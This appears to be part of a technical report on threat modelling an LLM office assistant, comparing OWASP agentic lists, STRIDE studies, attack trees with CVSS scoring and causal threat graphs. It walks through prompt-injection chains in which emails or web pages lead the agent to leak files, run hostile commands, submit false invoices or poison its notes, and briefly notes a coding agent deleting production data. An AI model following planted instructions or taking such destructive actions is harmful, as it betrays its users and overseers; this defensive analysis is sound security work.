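| Entry | Does it apply? | Related chains |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Yes, through text in emails and web pages | All ten |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Yes, because each chain uses a legitimate tool | All ten |
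| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Yes, because the assistant uses its own access to act on a stranger's text | All ten |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Depends on who supplies the model and tools | None |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Yes, through the shell | 3–6 |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Yes, through the notes | The delayed variants |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | No, because there is only one agent | None |
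| ASI08 Cascading failures | Possibly, if a false note misleads later sessions | The delayed variants |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Yes, if the approver trusts the assistant's account of an invoice | 7, 8 |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Possibly, if the assistant departs from its task unprompted | None |

Six entries clearly apply, three depend on details and one does not apply. A reviewer who wrote one example for each entry would probably find three of the ten chains. For ASI01, the obvious example is an email that makes the assistant send out private files (chain 1). OWASP illustrates this entry with hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. For ASI05, the obvious example is an email that leads to a harmful command (chain 5), and for ASI09 it is a false invoice (chain 7).

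The other seven chains use a different input or a different action. A reviewer could find them by applying each entry to every input and every tool, but that repeats the multiplication from the inventory. The two fetch chains are the easiest to miss because no agentic entry has a name that suggests web addresses. The 2026 LLM list is more helpful here because its entry on improper output handling now covers software that automatically loads addresses from a model's output.

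### Do newer lists find multi-step attacks?

A common objection to threat lists is that reviewers check weaknesses one at a time, while attackers combine them. *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI*, from Straiker, a company that sells agent security, argues that the entries in OWASP's agentic list can lead to one another. For example, a hijacked goal can lead to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent's confident output.

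Newer lists include more of the steps in such attacks. OWASP has entries for memory and for communication between agents, and MAESTRO has cross-layer threats. Huang describes an attack that passes through three layers. The attacker exploits a flaw in the infrastructure to reach a running agent, then puts malicious data into the agent's data store, and that data corrupts the model's next update.

Finding such attacks in a particular system is harder. MAESTRO lists five types of cross-layer threat, and Huang tells the analyst to examine how the layers interact. But the seven layers can form 210 ordered sequences of three different layers (7 × 6 × 5), and Huang provides no procedure for going through them.

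The answers in the agentic table can stay the same even when a design change removes direct chains. Keeping web text away from the office assistant's shell would remove chains 4 and 6, leaving eight direct chains instead of ten. A reviewer would still give the same ten answers, because a web page could still hijack the assistant's goal and an email could still lead to a command.

Cline's breach raises the same problem. A reviewer using the agentic list could have marked goal hijack and unexpected code execution as risks for the issue-sorting workflow. The supply chain entry might even have led them to check how Cline built its releases. But the route Khan found depended on two workflows sharing a cache, a detail specific to Cline that no general list could include.

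Analysts can still use lists to study multi-step attacks if they add the connections themselves. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed. It matched attack patterns to ATLAS techniques, arranged them into an attack flow, and used the flow to identify chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) also describes a knowledge graph for ATLAS, which could make this work easier. The analyst would still have to check whether a given system contains each connection.

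The reply to the objection is about half right. Newer threat lists help a reviewer recognise more kinds of attack step, including delayed attacks through memory, but the reviewer still has to work out which steps connect.

### What people find with STRIDE

People using a threat list can still miss threats that are on it. Scandariato and colleagues measured this with 57 final-year master's students in computer science, over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital newspaper-publishing system with no security controls. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Two security experts independently judged their reports and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats.

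The experts used two standard measures. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of the threats that apply to the system that the team reports:

precision = correct threats / (correct threats + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats / (correct threats + overlooked threats)

On average, a team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including write-up time. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats.

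In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version with authentication and authorisation. They drew much larger diagrams, and their productivity fell to 0.5 correct threats per hour. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31. These figures are weaker evidence because there were only four teams and only one expert checked the reports, but they are consistent with the earlier results.

The recall figure is worse than it looks, because the experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in STRIDE's own checklists and applied to the system. The teams therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the applicable threats in a catalogue they had been told to use. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the teams, and the students' questionnaire answers suggested that they did not realise how much they had missed.

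Professionals might do better, though these students had more STRIDE training than Microsoft's practitioners typically had. The study also covered only one system, and it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have found more threats. Two later experiments compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports that Scandariato and colleagues' figures are similar to those for the per-element variant, but that the different conditions rule out a direct comparison.

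The order of work may also matter. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) studied two threat-analysis techniques in industry. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who considered it last, and described attack scenarios in detail. The risk-last group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. For the office assistant, this suggests starting with the shell, outgoing email and payments instead of working through all 58 checks in order.

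### Automating the review

Automation might help with recall because fatigue doesn't affect a program during a long list of checks. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) built a system that reviews an agent from a picture of its architecture. They added a seventh category to STRIDE, "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, which includes prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool calls and interference with the model's reasoning.

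Several vision-language models, which take images as well as text, examine the diagram separately. Each lists threats, the components they affect and possible defences. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a reasoning model, then compares the lists and writes a single threat model.

Bandara and colleagues trained the vision-language models on about 1,200 automatically generated records containing diagrams and threats, with a sixth of the records reserved for testing. The evaluation consists of training curves and example outputs. In an example diagram, one model found only prompt injection before training, but also found context poisoning and an unsafe tool call afterward. A second model improved similarly.

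These examples show that training made the models list more kinds of threat, but not how often the models were right. Although Bandara and colleagues claim that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, they report no precision, recall or accuracy figure, even for the records they set aside. They also acknowledge that the training curves show signs of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones. For the last stage, they show only an example in which gpt-oss combines the other models' answers.

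Their claim that the system reduces the need for human experts is therefore premature. A convincing test would run the system on diagrams of real agents, have experts list the threats independently, and compare the system's list with theirs as Scandariato and colleagues did. Even a system that passed would miss threats to anything left out of the diagram.

### Where lists help most

Threat lists are most useful for raising issues the team would otherwise miss. Scandariato and colleagues saw some evidence of this when four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first, every team neglected authentication, although the assignment had asked for it. After using STRIDE, they required hard-to-guess passwords and sessions that expire, and they considered how customers could tell the genuine service from a fake. The comparison was small and had no control group, and practice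 may have improved the second attempt.

MAESTRO's fifth layer also reveals a gap in the office assistant's inventory. The layer lists leaks of sensitive information through logs and monitoring dashboards, but the inventory has no entry for logs. A complete log of the assistant's tool calls would contain the text of every private file it had read. Once the reviewer adds the log as a store and finds out who can read it, the later methods can include it too.

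A shared vocabulary also saves work when several organisations are involved. If a supplier reports a problem under OWASP's code ASI06, for example, the office assistant's owner knows to look at the notes. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* uses OWASP's codes to describe what the company's products detect, and FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes the entries in a governance framework for AI. The 2026 LLM list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, is also meant to provide a common language.

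Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) warns that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Working through a threat list can also become a checkbox exercise, so for each entry that applies, the reviewer can write a sentence naming the input, the tool and the harm. A designer can do little with "ASI06 applies", whereas "text from an email can enter the notes and lead to a shell command next week" describes a route that someone can test.

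## Working backward from a goal with attack trees

An attack tree records how separate threats combine into one attack, which a threat list leaves the reviewer to work out. The analyst starts from something an attacker might want, asks what would achieve it, repeats the question for each answer, and stops at steps simple enough to judge directly.

### Goals, alternatives and joint steps

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) explains the technique with a tree for breaking into a safe. The root is the attacker's goal, opening the safe. Below it are four ways to do this: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly and come back later. Each becomes a smaller goal with its own branches. The leaves are steps that the analyst does not break down further.

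The attacker needs only one branch under an OR node, as with the four ways into the safe, but needs every branch under an AND node. To overhear the combination, for example, the attacker has to listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

The analyst then gives each leaf a value and works upward. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when at least one branch is, and an AND node is possible only when all its branches are. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

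An analyst can use attack costs to estimate the effect of a defence before paying for it. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. A pay rise might make that person demand $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would then rise only to $60,000, the cost of threatening them instead.

Schneier also drew a tree for reading a message encrypted with PGP, an email security program. The tree contains attacks much easier than breaking the encryption key, such as recording the passphrase as the user types it. Users worried about the length of their keys, but a longer key would not prevent these attacks.

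Other researchers have since extended the method. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) identifies more than 30 approaches based on directed acyclic graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows never form a loop. *New Directions in Attack Tree Research* (Gadyatskaya and Trujillo-Rasua) lists a sequential AND (SAND) node alongside the two original nodes. A SAND node requires the attacker to complete every branch in a set order.

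### Three trees for the office assistant

The office assistant needs one tree for each of its three harms. The tree for disclosure looks like this in outline:

**Goal: private files disclosed** (steps 1 and 2 in either order, then step 3)

1. Plant an instruction (either one)
   - in an email
   - on a web page
2. Get a private file read
3. Send the data out (any one)
   - in an email
   - in a shell command that uploads it
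   - in the address of a web page

The tree has two ways to plant the instruction, one way to read a file and three ways to send the data, which gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 chains. These are the six disclosure chains from the inventory.

The first two steps can happen in either order, so they form an ordinary AND, but sending has to come last. A user may ask the assistant to summarise a private file before it opens the stranger's email, so the file is already in the context. A guard that only blocks file access after the assistant has read a stranger's text would miss this case. An analyst who wrote all three steps as a sequential AND could easily overlook it.

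The tree also shows how many attack chains each guard would block. If the assistant could somehow reliably ignore instructions in web pages, three chains would remain. Blocking its access to private files would leave none, because every chain requires that access.

That last result depends on how finely the analyst divides the steps. The assistant can read a private file with its file tool or with a shell command. Splitting step 2 into these two options gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 chains, and all of them could work. A designer who removed the file tool and marked step 2 "impossible" would block only six of them. Counts from two trees are therefore comparable only if the trees are equally detailed.

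The other two trees are smaller, with two chains each, which brings the total to ten. To compromise the host, the attacker plants an instruction and the assistant runs a command that installs hostile software. To take money, the attacker plants a false invoice, the assistant submits it, and the approver accepts it.

All three trees repeat the planting branch. If the designer later lets the assistant read calendar invitations, the analyst has to add a leaf to each tree, and the total rises to 9 + 3 + 3 = 15. A missed leaf would be hard to notice. A single graph could avoid this by including the shared branch only once.

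Attack trees usually leave out accidents because their roots are attackers' goals. Shostack (2014) notes in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of his book on threat modelling, that some trees have a problematic state at the root instead. "Private files disclosed" already describes a state, so the analyst can add a branch in which the assistant attaches the wrong file to a routine email.

### A healthcare assistant in three trees

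An attack-defence tree also includes the defender's measures, each attached to the step it obstructs. In the office assistant's money tree, human approval would attach to the payment step. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) stress in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* that managers and product owners, as well as security analysts, have to be able to use such trees.

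*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) gives a detailed example for an LLM agent, a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians using electronic health records. An orchestrator plans the tasks, calls the tools and keeps the intermediate results. Outside services, such as translators and medical knowledge bases, supply further text.

Their earlier work had produced a catalogue of threats to this design, based on STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list. They arranged those threats under three attacker goals:

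| Attacker's goal | Branches they scored |
|---|---|
| Intervene in medical procedures | Prompt injection, poor session management, orchestration errors, model tampering, interception of web traffic |
| Leak health records | Compromise of a user's session, compromise of the model's session, extraction of data from the model |
| Disrupt access | Prompt flooding, orchestrator abuse, resource exhaustion, failure of an outside tool, prompt injection, model tampering, access control abuse |

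Each attack path has preconditions (what must already have gone wrong), an execution step (the attack itself) and a final impact (the goal the attacker reaches). *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) illustrates this with indirect prompt injection. The precondition is that the assistant uses text from an outside source without sanitizing it. In the execution step, the attacker hides an instruction in that source. The impact might be that the assistant recommends a drug the patient must not take.

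This division helps in deciding where to put defences. Stronger authentication makes some preconditions harder to meet, restricting which tasks the orchestrator may run makes execution harder, and narrowing access to records limits the damage.

### Scoring the paths

To compare paths, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. One component of a CVSS score, exploitability, measures how easily an attacker could use the flaw. In version 3.1 the formula is:

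E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Each factor takes one of a few fixed values:

| Factor | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | The access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
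| UI, user interaction | Whether a legitimate user has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The easiest kind of attack works over a network under ordinary conditions and needs no prior access or help from a user. It gets the maximum score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

The healthcare assistant exists only as a design, so it has no confirmed flaws to score. For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a similar flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and used its values. Where the catalogue had no match for an attack on a language model, they adapted the values of the closest entry.

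They combine the scores as follows. An OR node takes the maximum of its branches, because the attacker will choose the easiest. An AND node takes the minimum, because the hardest step determines the difficulty. A whole path, with preconditions P followed by execution step V, takes the lower of the two scores:

E(path) = min(E(P), E(V))

The score counts impact only once, at the root. Each goal has a high impact rating for one property: integrity for medical procedures, confidentiality for records, and availability for access. That rating adds 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 points. A path with the maximum exploitability has a base score of 3.89 + 3.60, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

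Nagaraja and Bahsi also reason that an attacker with a stable foothold will find the next step easier than one whose foothold depends on rare timing. They therefore replace the execution step's attack complexity with the majority value (low or high) among the preconditions. A tie counts as high.

### Four ways to defend the assistant

The most detailed results are for prompt injection aimed at medical procedures. The tree has five alternative preconditions, each a way to gain control of what reaches the model. The table shows how each precondition changes under the strongest set of controls that Nagaraja and Bahsi apply.

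| Precondition | Score before | Control | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's account hijacked | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short-lived session tokens | 0.71 |
| A user's machine hijacked | 3.89 | Sessions tied to a verified device | 1.62 |
| A malicious user | 2.84 | Permissions limited by role | 1.23 |
| A stolen access key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 |
| Interception of web traffic | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |

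Before any defence, the easiest precondition scores 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the execution step keeps its low complexity and also scores 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi then compare four sets of defences:

| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Base score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| One major precondition hardened | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
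| All preconditions hardened | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Execution step hardened | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Both hardened | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to a verified device helps only a little on its own, because an attacker can still hijack an account or be a malicious user. Measures at the execution step, such as normalising the text and keeping outside data in marked fields, lower the path's score to 2.22 without any change to the preconditions. Adding human approval to hardened preconditions does not lower the score further, although Nagaraja and Bahsi see it as a useful last safeguard for high-impact clinical actions.

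For orchestration errors, defences at the execution step work better. Restricting the orchestrator to approved tasks, checking their order and verifying signatures lower the path's score to 1.62, the same as hardening everything. An owner who looked only at these scores could skip hardening everything, which is more expensive.

The cost levels run from 1 to 4 and cover engineering effort, infrastructure, daily operations and inconvenience to users. They rank individual controls and cannot be summed to give the cost of a set. The table rates hardening all the preconditions of prompt injection as "2–3" and hardening just one as "3", although the first set contains the second and five more controls. The table therefore cannot show which set gives the largest reduction relative to cost, which was one of the study's research questions.

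Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude logging and alerts from the score because these help the defender respond but don't make any attack harder.

### Testing the scores

Of the 15 branches in the three trees, 13 have a base score of 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their assumptions that most of the attacks work over a network with no special access and that each goal has the same impact value. They recommend using the scores to compare defences and the trees to find weaknesses. That is sensible, but it means the initial scores are little help in deciding which branch to address first. Their companion paper, which relied on judgement, did separate the branches, rating the likelihood of prompt injection at 4 on a five-point scale and that of model tampering at 2 to 3.

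Because OR nodes take the maximum, closing one of two equally easy routes doesn't change the score. The score correctly measures the attacker's best option, but it hides progress. For example, keeping web pages away from the office assistant would remove five of its ten chains, but the score would stay the same because email is just as easy. It therefore helps to check the list of remaining chains as well as the score.

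Taking the minimum at AND nodes has the opposite weakness, because an attack with five difficult steps scores the same as an attack with one. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, all five would succeed about 3% of the time. Schneier's method avoids this problem because it adds the costs of the steps.

The majority rule for attack complexity is harder to defend. Suppose the execution step works over a network, needs a low level of privilege and requires no user interaction, as in one of the paper's own examples. It scores 2.84 with low complexity and 1.62 with high complexity. The equations then give these results, with each easy route scoring 2.84:

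| Routes to the precondition | Preconditions | Execution | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two easy routes | 2.84 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| One easy route | 2.84 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| One easy route and one hard route | 2.84 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

A system with one easy route scores 2.84. If someone discovers an additional, harder route, the resulting tie makes the execution step count as highly complex, and the score falls to 1.62. The system now looks safer even though the attacker has gained an option. Defences can distort the score in the same way. If a system has two easy routes, closing one leaves the score at 2.84, but making one harder lowers it to 1.62.

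Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the treatment of ties as conservative. For a risk score, the cautious choice would be low complexity, because that gives the higher score. But changing the tie rule would only postpone the problem, since two hard routes could still outvote one easy route. A better repair is to score each route separately, using its own complexity for the execution step, and then take the maximum:

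E(path) = max over all routes i of min(E(pᵢ), E(V with the complexity of pᵢ))

With this formula, all three rows of the table score 2.84, and adding a route can never lower the score. The formula also reproduces all five path scores for prompt injection, because wherever the majority came out high, the preconditions already limited the score. The flaw therefore didn't change those published scores, but it could mislead someone who applied the method to a different system.

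Where indirect prompt injection sits in the tree matters more for agents. Nagaraja and Bahsi place it below the five preconditions, as something an attacker does after gaining control of the prompt channel. But someone who plants text in an outside knowledge base doesn't need to hijack an account or steal a key. Their companion paper gives indirect injection a different precondition, the use of outside text without cleaning it. If the tree did the same, that branch could stay at 3.89 after the hospital had hardened all five preconditions, and the reported fall to 1.62 would apply only to direct injection. The separate branch is accurate for the office assistant, because a stranger only has to send an email.

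Nagaraja and Bahsi also assumed the benefit of the execution defences, without attacking a working system to test it. They decided that measures such as marking outside text as data would raise the attack complexity from low to high, which multiplies the score by 0.44/0.77, a 43% reduction. A weak filter would get the same reduction as a strict separation of data from instructions. Attackers can easily reword an injection, so the lower scores for text filters need testing before anyone relies on them.

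### Do trees find more threats?

Experiments have compared attack trees with misuse cases, another established technique. A misuse case describes how a hostile person could interact with a system to cause harm, much as a use case describes how a legitimate user accomplishes something with it. The analyst therefore works from the system's functions instead of a tree of goals.

In an experiment Opdahl and Sindre published in 2009, students used both attack trees and misuse cases to identify security threats, and found more with attack trees. Karpati, Redda and colleagues repeated the comparison with practitioners in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014). They confirmed the result but consider the two techniques complementary.

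The agreement between students and practitioners makes the finding more credible. But the experiments compared attack trees with misuse cases, so they don't show that attack trees would outperform STRIDE or an agentic threat list. Both experiments also predate LLM agents. People who find more threats with attack trees may still miss most of them, just as the students using STRIDE missed most threats with the catalogue in front of them.

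### Goals that nobody wrote down

The main weakness of an attack tree is that it covers only the goal at its root. Shostack warns that without the right roots, an analyst can miss entire groups of attacks.

The office assistant's trees have a gap of this kind. The assistant can send email to any address, so a planted instruction could make it send customers a fraudulent link from the company's account. The message need not contain private data. None of the three trees includes this attack, because it does not disclose files, compromise the host or directly cost the company money. A fourth tree, with deceiving customers as the root goal, would add two chains.

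A defender of attack trees could reply that attackers' goals are few and known. Attackers keep inventing new ways to phrase an injection, but they still want to steal, alter or disrupt something, and owners usually know what they most need to protect. Nagaraja and Bahsi's three healthcare goals fit this pattern, with one each for integrity, confidentiality and availability.

An analyst can use the same three properties to look for missing roots by asking whether someone could read, alter or block access to each asset. For the office assistant's private files, the inventory lists only reading, but the shell could also overwrite or delete them. The coding agent at PocketOS caused this kind of loss when it deleted production data.

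The reply is therefore largely right about broad goals, but broad goals make the branches harder to complete. "Intervene in medical procedures" is an obvious goal for a healthcare assistant, yet the tree below it still had indirect injection in the wrong place. Shostack gives the example of an attacker who freezes a safe with liquid nitrogen and then hits it with a hammer. Someone who asks how to open the safe without the combination might not think of that. No rule determines how many branches a node should have, so the analyst cannot tell from the tree whether it is finished.

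Working backward can nonetheless find exposures that a review of the agent alone would miss. For an attacker targeting a software publisher like Cline, an unauthorised release is an obvious goal. The analyst would ask what can change a release and find the source code, the publishing credentials and the components that the nightly workflow loads from its cache. The analyst would then ask what can write to that cache and find the workflow that sorts bug reports, provided someone knew that the two workflows shared the cache.

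Other people can help find missing branches. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to extend and repeating this as needed, possibly over several months. Drawing the tree in a group may work less well. Shostack describes a team that collected threats to elections but failed to sort them into a tree in a facilitated meeting, so individuals did it instead. He also advises marking a blocked step instead of deleting it, so that later readers can see that someone considered it and can test whether the block works.

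A more mechanical check is to confirm that every tool in the inventory appears in at least one tree, or that the analyst can explain why it doesn't. The office assistant's tool for writing notes appears in none of the three trees above. An analyst looking for where it belongs finds the delayed variants of the ten chains, which give the planting branch four leaves instead of two.

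## Causal graphs from untrusted input to consequence

The office assistant's three attack trees all repeat the step of planting an instruction. A causal threat graph includes that step once and connects it to every action and harm that could follow. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose using such a graph to trace an attack from content a stranger controls, through the model, to the damage.

### Building the graph

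Each node in the graph is a stage in the agent's pipeline or a state of the system. An arrow, called an edge, from one node to another means that a compromise of the first can lead to a compromise of the second. The analyst labels each edge with the attacker's technique and any precondition. Guards, such as filters and permission checks, also belong on edges because they interrupt the attack between two stages. In one of Dehghantanha and Homayoun's examples, an attacker's web page leads through indirect prompt injection to a malicious command, which modifies a system file when run.

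An analyst can build the graph from the inventory in five steps:

1. Create a node for each untrusted input, context, privileged action and harm.
2. Draw an edge wherever one node can directly influence another.
3. Label the edge with the technique and the precondition.
4. Write each guard on the edge it covers, and keep the edge in case the guard fails.
5. Follow the edges from every input to every harm, and record each complete path as a chain.

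Leaving aside its notes, the office assistant has ten nodes and eleven edges:

| Edge | From → to | Technique | Precondition | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email → context | Instruction hidden in a message | The assistant opens the message | None |
| 2 | Web page → context | Instruction hidden in a page | A task leads to the page | None |
| 3 | Context → send email | Planted recipient and content | The model follows the text | None |
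| 4 | Context → shell command | Planted command | The model follows the text | None |
| 5 | Context → payment | False invoice | The model takes it as genuine | Human approval |
| 6 | Context → fetch | Planted web address | The model follows the text | None |
| 7 | Send email → private files disclosed | Data in the message | Private data is in the context | None |
| 8 | Shell command → private files disclosed | Upload | The shell can read the files and reach the internet | None |
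| 9 | Shell command → host compromised | Hostile software | The host account can install it | None |
| 10 | Payment → money lost | Transfer to the attacker | The payment account has funds | None |
| 11 | Fetch → private files disclosed | Data in the address | Private data is in the context | None |

Two edges lead into the context, and five paths lead from there to a harm: one each through email, payment and fetch, and two through the shell. The graph therefore contains 2 × 5 = 10 chains, the same ten listed in the inventory.

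When the assistant gains a new input, such as calendar invitations, the analyst adds only one edge into the context, rather than a leaf in each of three trees, and the total rises to 3 × 5 = 15.

The graph also reflects a design change that did not change any answer on the agentic threat list. Suppose the designer keeps web text away from the part of the assistant that runs commands. The analyst now draws two contexts. One receives email and web pages and can send email, pay and fetch, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 chains. The other receives only email and can run commands, which gives 1 × 2 = 2 chains, so the total falls from ten to eight.

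That total holds only if the two contexts share nothing. If both can use the assistant's notes, web text can still reach the shell through those notes. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) reviews 197 works on multi-agent systems and warns about this problem. Blocking one step does not protect the system if another route stays open.

The analyst also has to decide where a chain ends. Dehghantanha and Homayoun separate attackers' goals into outcomes, such as stolen data or fraud, and enablers, which mainly give the attacker more leverage. A compromised host is an enabler, since hostile software could upload the private files later. Adding an edge from "host compromised" to "private files disclosed" would increase the number of chains from 10 to 12. The 10 chains stop at the first harm, which is simpler but understates how serious host compromise is.

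To cover accidents, the analyst can add a separate starting node for the model's own mistakes, with an edge into the context. This adds five chains that involve no attacker.

### Five reference paths

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five common attack paths, which an analyst can compare with a finished graph.

| Path | What happens | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A user's prompt leads directly to tool misuse | Possible only if someone untrusted can give it tasks |
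| P2 | Content that the agent reads leads the model to misuse a tool | All ten chains |
| P3 | The attacker uses one tool to prepare the conditions for another | A planted note leads to a command in a later session |
| P4 | A poisoned document enters a searchable index, and a later query retrieves it | None, because it has no such index |
| P5 | One agent passes malicious text or forged messages to others | None, because there is only one agent |

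P3 is especially useful for finding missing edges. For example, the edge list above omits a route in which the assistant's shell writes a file into the private folder and the assistant later reads that file as if it were trustworthy. Such an attack is hard to detect because each step can look harmless on its own. The route that Khan found at Cline, from an issue title to the release workflow's cache, combined P2 with P3.

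The two researchers say the five paths capture the majority of observed exploits. Their evidence comes mainly from 14 peer-reviewed papers and five major preprints, so their claim is about published research. Attacks outside the five paths still belong in the graph.

### Privilege Escalation Distance

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also derive a number from the graph, Privilege Escalation Distance (PED). Let U be the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions. Then:

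PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and all π in Π

Here dist(u, π) is the number of edges on the shortest directed path from input u to action π. Each edge counts as one unless the analyst assigns it a different weight. Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret a higher PED as more barriers to escalation.

The assistant's PED is 2 because an email reaches the context in one step and the context leads to an outgoing email in a second. Three design changes show how the design affects PED. The first removes the shell, the second requires human approval for outgoing email, and the third passes all email and web pages through a summariser before they reach the context.

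| Design | Disclosure chains | Host chains | Money chains | Chains with no guard | PED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| No shell | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Approval for outgoing email | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Unguarded summariser | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Removing the shell cuts the number of chains from ten to six and eliminates one of the three harms, but PED stays at 2 because the attacker can still use email. Requiring approval for outgoing email also leaves PED at 2, since nobody has to approve a shell command or a fetch. Only the summariser raises PED, although it closes no chain and adds no guard. A planted instruction can survive in a summary, and the summariser is itself a model that could follow it.

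PED also depends on how finely the analyst draws the graph. Splitting every edge from the context to an action into three steps (the model's output, the tool call and the completed action) would raise PED from 2 to 4 without any change to the software. PED does not measure how many routes exist, how much harm they do or how well the guards work.

PED does have some uses. It is infinite if no path connects any untrusted input to any privileged action, however finely the analyst divides the steps. A drop in PED between two versions of an agent can also reveal a new shortcut, provided the analyst drew both graphs by the same rules. For example, PED would fall from 3 to 2 if a developer let email bypass the summariser. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's deployment checklist recommends reporting PED for critical effects, which would at least separate payments from harmless-looking fetches. In the assistant's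 graph, however, every privileged action is two steps from an untrusted input.

The distance would be more meaningful if guarded edges had a weight of 1 and unguarded edges a weight of 0. It would then be the smallest number of guards an attacker has to pass. The assistant would score 0 in all four designs because each one leaves an unguarded route.

Designers can also give each edge the weight −ln(p), where p is the chance that the attacker completes that step. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so the shortest path would be the one most likely to succeed if the steps were independent. For example, two independent steps with chances of 0.5 and 0.1 would both succeed 5% of the time. But few designers know these chances, and an attacker who can reword an email and try again will change them.

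### Cutting paths without disabling the agent

Counting chains by harm is more useful to a designer than PED. It shows that removing the shell prevents host compromise but leaves four ways to disclose files. The designer can then look for a cut, a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from any untrusted input to the harms in question.

The smallest cut that blocks all three harms removes the two edges that bring email and web pages into the context, but it would also make the assistant useless for most office work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related point that some mathematical cuts are harder to enforce than others. The designer therefore needs to weight each edge by how much usefulness the agent would lose without it, and then find the cut with the lowest total weight.

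The following costs are invented:

| Restriction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Stop reading email | 10 |
| Stop reading web pages | 8 |
| Send email only to addresses the user has typed | 3 |
| Run commands on a disposable machine without internet access or private files | 2 |
| Pay only accounts that finance staff have verified | 1 |
| Fetch only addresses already found on the public web | 1 |

Everything passes through one context, so a complete cut has to block either both inputs or all four actions. Blocking the inputs has a total weight of 10 + 8 = 18, while restricting the actions has a total weight of 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. Restricting the actions leaves an assistant that can still answer mail, convert documents, pay suppliers and look things up. However, the restrictions may not stop every attack. The user might type the address of a customer who turns out to be the attacker, and a limited leak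 through public addresses may still be possible.

When each edge has its own weight, a computer can quickly find the cut with the lowest total weight, even in a large graph. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes the more general problem as choosing a set of cuts that breaks every dangerous chain with the least loss of usability. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The difficulty can arise when one control affects several edges at once or when an attack needs a combination of conditions. According to the paper, the set of dangerous chains may also be infinite, so a designer may be unable to list them all. Its practical solution is to fix where to cut for each type of stored or incoming content. For example, the agent can still make unavoidable web reads, but it then loses some of its high-risk capabilities.

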